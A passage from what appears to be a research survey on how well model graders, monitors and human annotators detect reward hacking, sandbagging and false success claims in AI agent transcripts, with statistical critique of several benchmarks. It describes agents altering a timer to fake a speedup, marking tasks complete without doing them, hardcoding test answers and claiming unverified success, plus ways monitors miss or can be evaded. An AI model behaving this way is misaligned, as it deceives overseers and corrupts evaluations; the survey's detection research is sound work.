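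A run may also contain faults other than the planted one. If the original run already contained a hack that nobody had noticed, a grader that flags it gets a lower precision score, because the correct flag is counted as a false positive. A human review of a sample of these apparent false positives would show how often this happens.

HackBench includes both planted and natural hacks, but its published scores pool them. Scoring the 41 natural runs separately would allow a direct comparison, though only a large difference would be detectable. If a grader found the hack in 70% of the natural runs, for example, the margin of error would be about 14 points either way. The comparison would also have to match runs by type of hack and length, since either could explain a difference in scores.

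## Comparisons with human readers

Real faults, unlike planted ones, have no labels, so researchers compare the verdicts of people and model graders on the same runs. But a person reading hundreds of commands may miss a fault. These comparisons therefore depend on how accurately both the people and the graders read transcripts.

### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose people and a grader read the same 1,000 runs. People flag 4% of them, the grader flags 3%, and both flag the same 1%.

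| | Grader flags the run | Grader passes the run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People flag the run | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| People pass the run | 20 | 940 | 960 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The grader and the human readers agree on 950 of 1,000 runs, or 95%. But if the human readers are right, the grader's recall is only 25% and its precision is 33%. A grader that passed every run would agree with the human readers more often, on 96% of runs.

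Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two readers would reach by chance:

κ = (P_o − P_e) ÷ (1 − P_e)

P_o is the share of runs on which the two raters agree, here 0.95. P_e is the share on which they would agree on average if each flagged as many runs as it actually did but picked them at random. P_e is 0.04 × 0.03 + 0.96 × 0.97 = 0.9324, so κ = (0.95 − 0.9324) ÷ (1 − 0.9324), or about 0.26. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 (the score of the grader that passes everything) means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

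Kappa also has a weakness, which is that it depends on how common faults are. A grader with 75% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate has a kappa of 0.62 if 20% of the runs are faulty, but 0.11 if 1% are. A grader with a low kappa for a rare fault can therefore still be useful for choosing which runs to read. The four counts in the table are more informative than percentage agreement or kappa alone.

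### Checking one fact or judging the whole run

Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, examine whether coding agents overstep their assignments, for example by changing files that nobody asked them to touch. Ordinary software can detect much of this by comparing the files before and after the run. For four of the checks, someone has to read the log:

- **Files read:** did the agent read all the files it needed, and no others?
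- **Instruction:** did it carry out the whole task?
- **Environment:** did it change its surroundings unnecessarily, for example by installing packages?
- **Resources:** did it waste computing time, for example by repeating a command that kept failing?

Three annotators with experience in AI research each labelled 200 runs on all four checks, and the majority vote became the reference label. The table gives each grader's agreement with that label, followed by kappa.

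| Check | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read | 96.5% (0.85) | 85.0% (0.08) | 85.0% (−0.01) |
| Instruction | 72.0% (0.37) | 68.5% (−0.12) | 70.5% (−0.03) |
| Environment | 92.5% (−0.01) | 98.0% (−0.01) | 74.0% (−0.01) |
| Resources | 93.5% (−0.02) | 98.0% (−0.01) | 48.0% (0.01) |

Gemini 3 Flash had the best average. Its verdicts matched people's on 92% to 97% of the narrow checks but on only 72% of runs for the instruction check. Do and colleagues explain that judging whether an agent followed its instructions requires tracking everything it did.

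Gemini's kappa of 0.85 on the file check is very good, but the check is close to mechanical, since the reader has a list of files and looks for each one in the log. Gemini's figures imply that only about 27 of the 200 runs received the less common answer, so a grader that always gave the more common one would have agreed with people about 86% of the time. The other two graders agreed with people 85% of the time.

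The same calculation for the instruction check shows that giving every run the same answer would have agreed with people on at least 75% of runs, more than any of the three graders did. Gemini's kappa of 0.37 means it picked up some real differences between runs, which a fixed answer cannot do. The other two graders' kappas were below zero.

The published figures imply that people marked only about one run in 200 for environment changes and three in 200 for wasted resources. Gemini flagged about 14 runs for environment changes and 10 for wasted resources, none of which people had marked. Do and colleagues reasonably attribute the low kappas largely to the rarity of these faults. That rarity also means that most of the 92% to 98% agreement is about runs where graders found no fault, and the sample can't show whether any of the graders would recognize a real one.

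This matters because Gemini 3 Flash also produced the study's figures for how often agents misbehave, including the finding that one combination of agent and model made unnecessary environment changes in 53% of runs. According to the human labels, every environment flag Gemini raised in the sample of 200 was wrong. Different instructions may explain part of the disagreement. The annotators had to mark doubtful cases of wasted resources as acceptable and ignore most file changes that another check already covered. The graders' prompts contained neither rule.

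Do and colleagues read the graders' explanations and found that most disagreements were in runs with exceptionally long logs. This fits the experiments in which graders missed more as transcripts got longer. But people can also overlook more in a long log, so some of these disagreements may be human errors. The majority vote also doesn't show how often the three annotators disagreed with one another. Agreement of 72% is poor if the annotators nearly always gave the same answer, but fairly good if they matched each other only 75% of the time.

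All three graders date from 2025, so stronger ones existed when the study appeared in October 2026.

### Marking every error in a run

For TRAIL, Deshpande and colleagues had four annotators with expertise in software engineering and debugging examine 148 agent runs, one model call or tool call at a time. The annotators found 841 errors, labeled each with one of more than 20 types, and recorded the call where it occurred. In about 30 of the runs, an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to fix bugs from SWE-bench. In the others, agents searched the web to answer questions. Wrongly formatted output and disobeyed instructions accounted for 42% of the errors. This mix is partly artificial, because the researchers gave the bug-fixing agent extra constraints, such as limits on output length, to provoke mistakes.

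The graders received the raw record of a whole run and had to list the errors in it. Under the strictest measure, an answer counts only if it gives both the type and the location of an error correctly. In May 2025 the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% overall, with 18% on the web research runs and 5% on the bug-fix runs. Three of the eight models couldn't process the longest records.

Those models are now well out of date. The newest scores come from Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, published in May 2026. They work at Deepchecks, which sells evaluation software, and they tested their own grading framework against models that read the whole run at once. These are the results for the bug-fixing runs:

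| Grader | Runs too long to grade | Error type (F1) | Location | Type and location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, whole run | 29.0% | 0.410 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, whole run | 25.8% | 0.330 | 0.072 | 0.003 |
| GPT-5.4, whole run | 22.6% | 0.504 | 0.070 | 0.014 |
| GPT-5.4 in the framework | 0% | 0.698 | 0.860 | 0.638 |

The framework grades each model call and tool call separately, sometimes with context from neighbouring calls. It also rates the agent as a whole, which can reveal problems such as repeated searches. Another model then translates the findings into TRAIL's error types. Madvil and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is the evaluation method rather than the model's ability.

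The location scores are the share of reported locations that match an error the annotators marked. They are a form of precision, so missed errors don't lower them. Deshpande and colleagues count 1,010 calls and other recorded operations in the bug-fixing runs, of which 192 contain a marked error. Picking locations at random would therefore score about 19%, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

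The models name the types of error fairly well, so their worse-than-random scores for locating errors probably reflect difficulty copying the location codes rather than a failure to find the errors. TRAIL identifies each location by a 16-character code, and a grader that reads the whole run has to copy the right code from a record that averages over 600,000 tokens. The framework avoids this problem because it already has the location of the call it is grading, and HackBench avoids it by numbering the commands. The improvement in naming error types, from 0.504 to 0.698, therefore probably better indicates how much the framework helps than the twelvefold improvement in location.

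Even so, 86% is far above chance, so grading one call at a time finds many of the places that people marked. The labels may favour this approach because the annotators also worked one call at a time. A fault that no single step reveals, like the skipped refund test, is harder to label that way.

In an October 2026 audit, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* simplified the task by asking for a single error step in each of 143 TRAIL runs. GPT-4o saw the name, status and attributes of each step. It never chose the exact error step, and it came within two steps in 18% of runs. In a run of 32 steps, a random guess would come that close about 15% of the time. Always choosing the middle step found the exact error in 3% of the bug-fixing runs. These results show why location scores should be compared with simple guesses, but they are weak evidence about current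 graders because GPT-4o is an old model.

TRAIL's annotators also gave each run an overall score. On the bug fixes, Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall scores had a correlation of 0.82 with theirs, even though it got the type and location right for only 5% of errors. With about 30 runs, the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.91. A grader may therefore sort runs roughly as people would but give a developer little help in finding what to fix. However, the same model's correlation on the web research was only 0.46, so the ability isn't general.

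### METR's reviewed transcripts

METR published MALT, a set of 10,919 transcripts, in October 2025. Contractors and METR staff reviewed 2,690 by hand and judged 1,014 to be benign. Most of the others come from agents that METR instructed to sandbag (perform below their ability). Only 103 are examples of unprompted reward hacking.

METR's graders read each transcript in pieces, with the first five messages repeated so that every piece included the task, and gave a suspicion score from 0 to 10. METR then set the threshold so that the graders flagged 5% of benign runs, roughly as many false alarms as its staff could review during an evaluation. At that threshold, the best recall was 87% for reward hacking and 78% for sandbagging. The best grader was GPT-5. The 87% is uncertain by about 6 or 7 points either way because there were so few examples of reward hacking.

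Hiding the agent's reasoning had little effect on the detection of reward hacking, but it made sandbagging harder to detect. METR suggests that reward hacking leaves traces in the code, while sandbagging may leave only what looks like an ordinary failure. This matches Xu's argument about missing evidence. The experiment is limited because few of the reward hacking runs had visible reasoning, and all the instructed sandbagging came from one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Another model had edited the reasoning to remove references to the instructions, so the remaining text may be more explicit than the reasoning in real sandbagging would be.

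Some of the graders' mistakes were on easy cases. In one run, the agent was supposed to speed up a piece of code but instead altered the clock so that the scoring program measured elapsed time as a thousand times shorter than it was. A comment in the code described this effect. The grader o4-mini gave the run a score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not interfered with any timers. The human label is clearly right in this case, because anyone who reads the line can see what it does.

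A human label of "benign" is harder to trust, especially if nobody has read the whole run. METR presumes the 8,229 transcripts it didn't review are benign but expects about 6% of those labels, or about 490, to be wrong. By comparison, it lists at most 184 transcripts with unprompted misbehaviour of any kind. Some of the 490 may involve only minor behaviour, such as giving up early. METR avoided this problem in its grader results by using only the reviewed transcripts.

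### Single steps and whole tasks

The best data on how much people agree with one another come from two studies of agents that do tasks other than coding. The agents in *OSWorld-Pro* (September 2026) operate a desktop computer, and those in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) operate a phone.

In OSWorld-Pro, an annotator labelled every step of a run, and a reviewer labelled the same steps before seeing the annotator's work. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.99 on which subgoal a step was aimed at, 0.94 on whether it completed the subgoal, 0.87 on whether it made progress and 0.85 on whether the subgoal was feasible. The table compares their agreement with that of the best grader, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting. The step scores are macro-F1, which averages the F1 for each possible answer so that the rarer answer counts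 as much as the more common one.

| What they judged | Two people | GPT-5.6 Sol and people |
|---|---|---|
| Step: which subgoal | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Step: feasible | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Step: progress | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Step: completes the subgoal | 97.6 | 94.3 |
| Share of subgoals with the right final status | 95.6 | 94.1 |
| Task score (100 minus average error) | 96.0 | 93.0 |

The grader is within three points of a person on the score for a whole task, but 20 to 30 points behind on feasibility and progress. The whole-task score is more forgiving because it depends only on which subgoals the agent completed, and a subgoal counts as complete if the grader marks any step as completing it. A grader can choose the wrong step, or misjudge the progress of a dozen others, without affecting the score, so agreement on outcomes is weak evidence that it understands what happened in the runs.

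People also agreed least on feasibility and progress, so some of the grader's shortfall reflects ambiguity. For example, a step that adds both a feature and a bug can reasonably count as progress or not. But a second person reached 91.6 on feasibility, so ambiguity explains only a small part of the gap there. The grader was too optimistic about feasibility, especially with more reasoning. People considered the subgoal infeasible in 15.3% of cases, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 9.7% without extended reasoning and 5.1% at the highest reasoning setting.

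The phone study (August 2026) has one label per run, success or failure. Nine graduate students labelled 931 runs, with two to four students labelling each run. Pairs of students agreed 88.4% of the time, and they settled disagreements by discussion. About half of the runs were successful, so chance agreement was about 50% and kappa was roughly 0.77, much higher than the 0.26 in the example above, where agreement was 95%.

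The best grader in the phone study, Gemini 3 Flash with 48 screenshots from each run, matched the settled label 90.9% of the time. Across the six grading methods and five models that Wang and colleagues tried, accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%. Two human annotators agreed with each other 88.4% of the time, but this doesn't show that the best grader was more accurate than a person, because a mistake by either annotator can cause a disagreement. If annotators err independently and equally often, 88.4% agreement implies that each is right about 94% of the time, which is still above the grader.

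### The accuracy and cost of human reading

Few studies measure how accurately people read long coding transcripts. TRAIL comes closest, but its evidence is indirect. Reviewers checked the labels on 30 bug-fixing runs and changed 5.6% of the calls, which Deshpande and colleagues interpret as high agreement between annotators. Most calls contain no marked error, however, so a low rate of changes is easy to achieve. The reviewers also saw the existing labels, and people are likely to accept a label that looks plausible. OSWorld-Pro first used reviewers in this way too, but changed the procedure because they could point out particular mistakes yet found it hard to give complete feedback on such long runs.

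Researchers could test annotators directly by mixing runs with known faults into their ordinary work and counting how many of the faults they find. They could also estimate recall without planted faults by having two people read the same run independently. Suppose the first reader finds 12 errors, the second finds 10, and 8 of these are the same. The first reader found 8 of the second's 10, which suggests that the first reader's recall is 80% and that the run contains about 15 errors. Together they found 14, so they probably missed one. If some errors are hard for everyone to find, both readers will miss them and the estimated total will be too low.

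More is known about the time and cost of human annotation. A bug-fixing run in TRAIL took an annotator about 40 minutes, and four rounds of checking at 20 minutes each brought the total to two hours. The annotators earned $12.66 per run. SWE-Misbehavior's annotators earned $50 an hour. In OSWorld-Pro, an annotator needed 5 to 20 hours per task, and the whole project of 305 tasks took more than 5,000 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol graded all 305 for $250, or about 82 cents each.

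At the pace of TRAIL's human readers, one person would need about 6,700 hours to read 10,000 coding runs once, or 20,000 hours with all the checks, more than ten years of work. At $12.66 per run, the first reading would cost about $127,000, compared with $8,900 for Apollo Research's panel of three models. Longer runs would widen the difference. TRAIL's bug-fixing runs have about 33 recorded operations each, while the median HackBench run has 264 commands. If reading time grows in proportion, a person would need more than five hours to read a HackBench run of that length.

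These figures are why human labels usually cover a few hundred runs. They also make it tempting to use a model to help with the labelling, but then model graders are again being checked against labels that a model helped make. OSWorld-Pro barred its annotators from using language models and checked for signs that they had done so anyway.

### When agreement means that the grader is right

A grader's agreement with people is strong evidence that it is right when readers can check the answer directly in the record and independently reach the same one. Examples include whether the agent opened a certain file or altered a timer. For some other questions, people's opinion is the standard by definition. If a team wants to know whether its own maintainers would accept a change, the correct answer is whatever those maintainers would decide, though they differ among themselves.

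Agreement between a grader and a human reader is much weaker evidence that the grader is right when the reader can't check the answer. SWE-Misbehavior's annotators judged only what was in the log. If an agent reports a result that it never computed, and the harness has cut the output that would reveal this, a careful person and a careful grader may both read the log the same way and wrongly pass the run.

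Wrong labels also limit what a comparison can show. If a grader agrees with the labels on a share A of runs, and a share e of the labels is wrong, its true accuracy lies between A − e and A + e (or 100%, if that is lower). Agreement in the phone study was 90.9%, so if 5% of the labels were wrong, the grader's true accuracy would be between about 86% and 96%. That range is narrow enough to show that the grader is useful, but too wide to show whether it is better or worse than a person.

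When a fault is rare, a few wrong labels can greatly change a grader's measured recall. People marked about one of SWE-Misbehavior's 200 runs for an unnecessary environment change, and Gemini 3 Flash flagged about 14 others. If the annotators had overlooked a real fault in two of those 14, correcting the labels would raise agreement only from 92.5% to 93.5%, but would raise Gemini's recall from zero to two out of three. Rereading the 15 disputed runs would take a small fraction of the time spent on the original labelling. It would still miss any fault that both the annotators and Gemini had overlooked, so someone would also have to check a random sample of the runs on which they agreed.

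## Comparisons with replayed runs: cheating, honest failure and false success

If an agent works in a simulated system, researchers can look up what it achieved, or replay its recorded actions to find out how it got its score, without relying on a person's or a grader's reading of the log. They can then tell an agent that cheated from one that tried and made mistakes. They cannot do this from the gap between an agent's scores on SpecBench's visible and held-out tests.

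### Replaying a run and repairing the result

In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, published in November 2026, the independent researcher Kaushik Kezendirane explains this method with a clear example, a simulated office task. The agent receives a list of required orders. For each one, it must find the delivery records, enter how much arrived and cite the evidence. It then submits a report. The agent can see a score, which is the share of orders in the report that it has marked complete. A private check measures true progress, which is the share of required orders with a correct entry.

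The software allows two kinds of cheating. The agent can remove a required order from the report, or mark an order complete without doing the work. The table shows three scripted runs with six required orders.

| What the agent did | Visible score | True progress | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entered all six orders, with two wrong quantities and one entry with incomplete evidence | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
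| Did three orders, then marked all six complete | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Did three orders, then removed the other three from the report | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All three runs have the same score and the same true progress, so the gap between the two can't show which agents cheated. Kezendirane replays the recorded actions in a fresh copy of the simulator, confirms that every result matches the original, and checks each action for the two kinds of cheating. It then undoes the cheating in the final state and recalculates the score. Clearing the unearned completion marks leaves three of six orders complete, so the score drops to 0.5. Putting the removed orders back has the same effect. The agent that made mistakes has no cheating to undo, so its score stays at 1.0 and the run counts as an honest failure.

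A grader that trusts the agents' reports could easily get these cases the wrong way round. In the honest failure, the agent claims more than it achieved, while the report with three orders removed is literally true, like the final message of the shop run. However, the labels don't show intent, because an agent that removed an order after misunderstanding the task gets the same label as one that removed it to raise its score.

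### Graders against two fixed rules

Kezendirane had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, do a four-order version of the task 60 times without encouraging it to cheat. It attempted one of the two exploits in 14 runs and failed honestly in 35. Graders then read the full log of each run and a list of the changes each action made. One prompt listed the two exploits as the only actions that counted as manipulation. The other defined manipulation as any action that raises the visible score without real progress, and gave the two exploits as examples.

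| Grader | Prompt | Exploits caught (of 14) | Honest failures flagged (of 35) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | List | 13 | 20 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Effect | 4 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | List | 6 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Effect | 9 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Two fixed rules | None | 14 | 1 | 0.98 |

AUROC here measures how well a grader separates the exploits from the 29 honest failures whose visible score was higher than their true progress. Changing the 8B grader's prompt mostly traded missed exploits for false alarms. Gemini raised almost no false alarms with either prompt and still caught a fair share of the exploits. It was also much better at the task itself, completing 9 of 10 ordinary runs, while the 8B model completed 2 of 10. But the two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show that skill at the task explains the difference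 in grading.

The rules' near-perfect result is expected, because the rules and the labels use the same definitions of the two exploits. The result still shows that a short program is enough to detect an exploit when developers already know about it and the software logs the relevant action.

The graders did better without the list of changes, which was meant to help them. With the log alone, Gemini caught 10 or 11 exploits, depending on the prompt, and flagged at most 3 honest failures. The 8B grader's false alarms with the list prompt fell from 20 to 10.

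These results come from one person's work on one artificial task, with an agent that could rarely complete it. With only 14 exploits, Gemini's AUROC of 0.80 could be anywhere from 0.66 to 0.93. A follow-up with 300 runs used an even smaller agent, which attempted the known exploits only four times, too few to resolve this uncertainty. The follow-up did show that the 8B grader's false alarms had little to do with inflated scores. With the list prompt, that grader flagged 48% of honest failures and 35% of honest successes, and nearly all of those failures had a visible score below their true progress.

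### An exploit that no prompt mentioned

Kezendirane also tested an exploit that was missing from both the rules and the prompts. An agent that has finished two of its four required orders scores 50%. If it adds two optional orders to the report and completes them, it has finished four of six and its score rises to 67%, although it is no closer to finishing the task.

Gemini flagged none of the 5 scripted runs with this exploit, and none of 25 more in a later replication. In the replication, 82 of its 100 explanations mentioned the extra orders, but it treated the runs as unfinished work. That was correct under the list prompt but wrong under the effect prompt, because the extra orders had raised the score without real progress.

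The 8B grader, reading only the log, flagged all 25 of the later runs and none of 25 honest failures. But every explanation it gave included the false claim that the agent had removed required orders. A developer who checked the explanation would probably dismiss a correct flag.

A person might agree with Gemini's verdict, since the agent did the extra orders properly and this could look like misdirected effort instead of cheating. All 30 runs came from one script, so they are closer to one example than to thirty. Still, the result suggests that a better description of the run doesn't always lead to a better verdict, because the grader also has to work out how an action affected the score.

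### False success

An agent can also leave the scoring alone and claim to have finished. The claim is a false success if the state of the system shows that the task isn't done. False successes are still common among recent agents. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), 35 of 45 failed runs ended with a final report, and all 35 reports claimed that the agent had verified every requirement. In three cases the agent had noticed a discrepancy but blamed it on something else, such as a defect in its own tests.

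*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tests whether graders recognize such claims. Most of the data come from tau2-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. A run succeeds only if the final state matches the task specification. Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, produced 9,876 runs, of which 1,730 failed. Advani searched the closing messages of the failed runs for phrases that claim completion or admit failure. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 unclear cases. A hand check of 200 labels confirmed 91.5% of them.

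Five graders (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) judged whether the agent had completed its task. No combination of grader and prompt separated false successes from real ones with an AUROC above 0.65, and many results were close to chance. Graders that also received the benchmark's list of expected actions still scored no higher than 0.63.

Advani attributes the failure to confident closing language. On a completeness scale from 0 to 1, three of the graders scored runs that ended with a confident claim 0.27 to 0.36 points higher than runs that ended with an admission of failure, regardless of the outcome. But this can't be the whole explanation, because removing the closing message raised Sonnet 4.5's AUROC only from 0.58 to 0.64, and GPT-4o's from 0.49 to 0.52. The prompts may also have hurt accuracy by telling graders to return only a verdict and a confidence,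 since Apollo Research found that graders do worse if they can't write out their reasoning. Yet DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which reason before they answer, were no better than the others.

Simple statistical classifiers did better. They learn from labelled runs which words and word pairs are typical of a false success, and they reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 on tasks that were not in their training data. The labels depend on the wording of the closing message, but performance hardly changed when Advani removed that message, which suggests that the classifiers had learned more than its phrases. However, they don't verify anything, and much of what they learn is specific to one business. Their AUROC fell to about 0.7 when they had trained on the airline and graded the shop, or the reverse. One of them needed 50 to 100 new labelled examples of each kind to get back to about 0.8.

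The paper also claims that a classifier finds four to eight times as many false successes as the best grader for the same number of flags. This comparison is unfair to the grader. When each flagged 10% of its runs, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and Sonnet 4.5 found 13%. But the published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's runs and about 45% of the grader's. At that 45% rate, a grader that flags 10% of runs can find at most about 22% of the false successes, even if every flag is right.

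The results from Advani's other benchmark, AppWorld, are also weaker than they look. Coding agents there operate shopping, music and payment apps, then record in a database whether they succeeded. The best of three graders reached an AUROC of 0.54, while a classifier reached 0.95. But the graders had to decide whether the agent had completed its task, and the correct answer was always no, because their test set held only 100 false successes and 100 honest failures. A perfect grader that was equally sure of every answer would have had an AUROC of 0.5. The classifier had an easier question, because it had learned to predict from the commands whether the agent would claim success.

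### Short programs

Graders did much better when they judged short programs. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 hard contest problems in a folder where they could read and edit the tests. The graders saw the problem and the final code but not the transcript. On 145 problems with clear requirements, the graders judged solutions from Codex with GPT-5 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors as graders, and GPT-5 made one, a false alarm.

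With 290 solutions, this is good evidence that false alarms were rare, but much weaker evidence about recall, because the published results imply that only about four of the solutions were reward hacks. Apart from some spot checks, people reviewed only the solutions that a grader or an automatic check had flagged, so a hack that every method missed was probably labelled as legitimate work.

The other nine problems were ambiguous. One can be solved by any pair of numbers with a certain property, but its test accepts only one arbitrary pair, so an agent can hardly pass without copying the expected answer. Codex hardcoded answers to four of the nine ambiguous problems, compared with one of the 145 clear ones. GPT-5 made four errors grading the ambiguous problems, and Gabor and colleagues consider nearly all of those errors debatable.

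Held-out tests were less reliable than the graders. Across three agents, 14 solutions passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Seven were hacks, three were rough heuristics, and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed a case. Three other heuristic solutions passed every test.

### Comparing runs side by side

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) found graders far less reliable. Its benchmark, TRACE, has 517 transcripts, 268 of which contain a reward hack. Claude Opus 4.5 invented the transcripts, including the users' messages and the command outputs, and three engineers reviewed them. Nobody can replay these runs, so the labels rest on the engineers' judgement.

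GPT-5.2, the best of six models, had a "detection rate" of 45% when it graded one transcript at a time and 63% when it compared several in a group. This rate is macro-F1 over hacked and clean runs, not recall. When about half the runs are hacked, flagging at random scores about 50% and flagging nothing scores about 33%, so GPT-5.2's 45% probably means that it flagged too few runs. Claude Opus 4.5 certainly flagged too few, since all its flags were right but it found few of the hacks.

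Grouping may have helped because clean runs make a hack stand out. The graders identified types of hack more accurately when a larger share of the group was clean, which supports this explanation. But the prompt also told the graders to compare transcripts and find the outliers, which makes little sense with only one transcript. Given a group, the graders could infer from this instruction that there were hacks to find, so they may have become more willing to flag runs. Comparing AUROC with and without grouping would help separate these explanations. The grouped transcripts also came from different invented tasks, whereas a developer training an agent often has several attempts at the same task, which should be easier to compare.

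Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian read a sample of the graders' reasoning and found that many misses began with a correct observation. Graders excused a hack because the user had accepted the work, the agent had been open about the shortcut, or the hack looked like poor engineering. Gemini excused the extra orders in a similar way.

Newer graders are more accurate overall but still do worse on these transcripts. In *RH-Detect* (October 2026), two general-purpose models exceeded 93% accuracy across several datasets. The four strongest graders were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on TRACE and METR's MALT, which contain long records of tool use, than on the other sources.

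### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the graders had to find. In EvilGenie, the evidence is usually a few lines in a short file, such as a list of expected answers. On tau2-bench, a false success may look like any other run. The grader has to use the customer's request and the company's rules to work out what the agent should have changed, then compare that with what it did change. In TRACE, the grader often has to judge whether a shortcut defeats the purpose of the task.

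When the outcome is directly visible, a grader can often recognize a false success. In *RUIBench* (2026), Claude Code and Codex worked on robot tasks and claimed completion in 82% and 71% of their failed runs. A fresh model that saw only the final images recognized 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's, though these figures measure only recall. The agents had received the same images, so they had evidence of the failure but didn't use it.

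The choice of comparison runs also affects which grading errors a benchmark can reveal. A grader that treats every failed task as cheating would catch all 14 exploits in *Hacking or Just Failing?* but would also flag all 35 honest failures. HackBench couldn't reveal these false positives because all its runs contain hacks.

### Evidence outside the transcript

Fixed rules need a reliable record of what happened, and *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) presents software that makes one for coding benchmarks. The software logs which files the agent submits, what the scoring program receives and where the reward comes from, and rules then check the log. The researchers tested it on 144 runs, which included honest work on safe tasks, honest work on tasks with a loophole, and replays of known exploits. It gave a verdict on 126 runs and was right on 96% of those. It never classified an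 exploit as clean. A model given only the task, the transcript and the result was right 36% of the time.

The contrast between 96% and 36% probably overstates the advantage. On a yes-or-no question, 36% is worse than tossing a coin, so the model may have applied a different definition of an exploit. Zheng and colleagues also chose tasks that can't be decided without evidence from the run.

The rules could not settle every question, so the software passes some to model graders. In one run, the agent found the hidden answers in a public code repository, downloaded them and converted them into the required format. It broke no rule about files or permissions, and the file it submitted was correct. Recognizing the shortcut required understanding what the agent had downloaded.

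The transcript is still useful when a grader can inspect the final state. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, looked for harm done by agents rather than judging code quality. They gave the same model either the transcript or read-only access to the system where the agent had worked. Of 127 confirmed harms, the model found 66 both ways, 33 only by inspecting the system and 10 only by reading the transcript, and it missed the other 18. Most of the harms found only in the transcript had not changed the system, for example when an agent obeyed a malicious instruction that had no lasting effect.

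Flagging a run when either method reported harm would catch 86% of the harms, compared with 60% for the transcript alone. It would also raise more false alarms, between 14 and 20 on 86 harmless runs, because the transcript grader raised 6 and the system inspector raised 14. Setia and colleagues also tried giving one grader both sources, but it missed more harms than the system inspector. On one benchmark, the grader with both sources averaged 12.6 tool calls per run, compared with 24.1 for the system inspector.

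## Better graders, and graders used as rewards

The same model graded better when Setia and colleagues let it inspect the system in which the agent had worked. Other researchers have changed how the grader reads transcripts, given it the agent's internal states or made the code easier to check. These methods differ from the reminders, repeated grading and panels of graders described earlier, and developers can combine them.

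### Searching across many runs

Some faults are spread over several runs. In the shop example, one run might mark the refund test as skipped and explain that it is unreliable. A week later, another run might change how refunds are rounded and truthfully report that the suite passes. A grader that reads one transcript at a time may pass both runs, even though together they cause customers to get the wrong refunds.

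Stein, Brown and colleagues, in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, present Meerkat, a system that looks for such combinations. It receives a collection of transcripts and a rule written in ordinary language, and works in three steps:

1. It converts each transcript into a list of numbers (an embedding), so that transcripts with similar content have similar numbers.
2. It sorts the transcripts into groups by similarity, with smaller groups inside larger ones.
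3. A language model explores the groups, compares transcripts and looks for a set that together breaks the rule. It scores each transcript by how likely it is to belong to such a set.

In the hardest tests, a user had split a harmful project into six harmless-looking requests, which made up about 1% of a collection of 600 conversations. Stein and colleagues measured average precision, which means going down the list from the most suspicious conversation, calculating the share of conversations so far that are bad each time a bad one appears, and averaging the results. A random order would score about 0.01. On the biology cases, Meerkat with Qwen3.5 scored 0.142, while a grader that read each conversation separately scored close to zero. Meerkat's ranking is far better than chance, but someone working down the list would still read mostly harmless conversations.

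A simpler monitor based on Bayesian statistics did about as well as Meerkat on ten of the cybersecurity cases, scoring 0.11 to Meerkat's 0.10. Stein and colleagues also found that an attacker who knew how Meerkat worked could reduce its score to about chance.

The gains were smaller for reward hacking by coding agents. These tests used collections of 10 to 100 runs, of which one to five runs contained hacks. A grader that read each run separately already did fairly well, as expected if most hacks are visible within a single run. Giving a model the whole collection without the groups often failed, especially with larger collections.

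Meerkat did better with more reasoning on one hard case. Stein and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 ten times at each of four reasoning settings and counted a run as successful if its AUROC was above 0.5, meaning only that it did better than chance. One run in ten succeeded at the lowest setting and five in ten at the highest, which used 13 times as many reasoning tokens. With so few runs, chance could explain the difference. If the 10% success rate is right, 13 runs at the lowest setting would use about as many reasoning tokens as one at the highest and have a 75% chance of including at least one success (1 − 0.9¹³), although an auditor would still have to work out which run to believe.

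Meerkat has also found cheating in real benchmark results. Stein and colleagues used it with Claude Opus 4.6 on 364 runs from the submission that led the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard in March 2026. They concluded that the submission's software had supplied answers to the agent in an instruction file. On two tasks, the file clearly contained the exact answer. When they replaced the runs that mentioned the file with results from the next-best submission using the same model, the pass rate fell from 81.8% to 71.7%, which would have put the submission in 14th place. On CyBench, a set of security exercises, they found cheating in 16 of 464 successful runs, about four times as many as earlier audits had reported.

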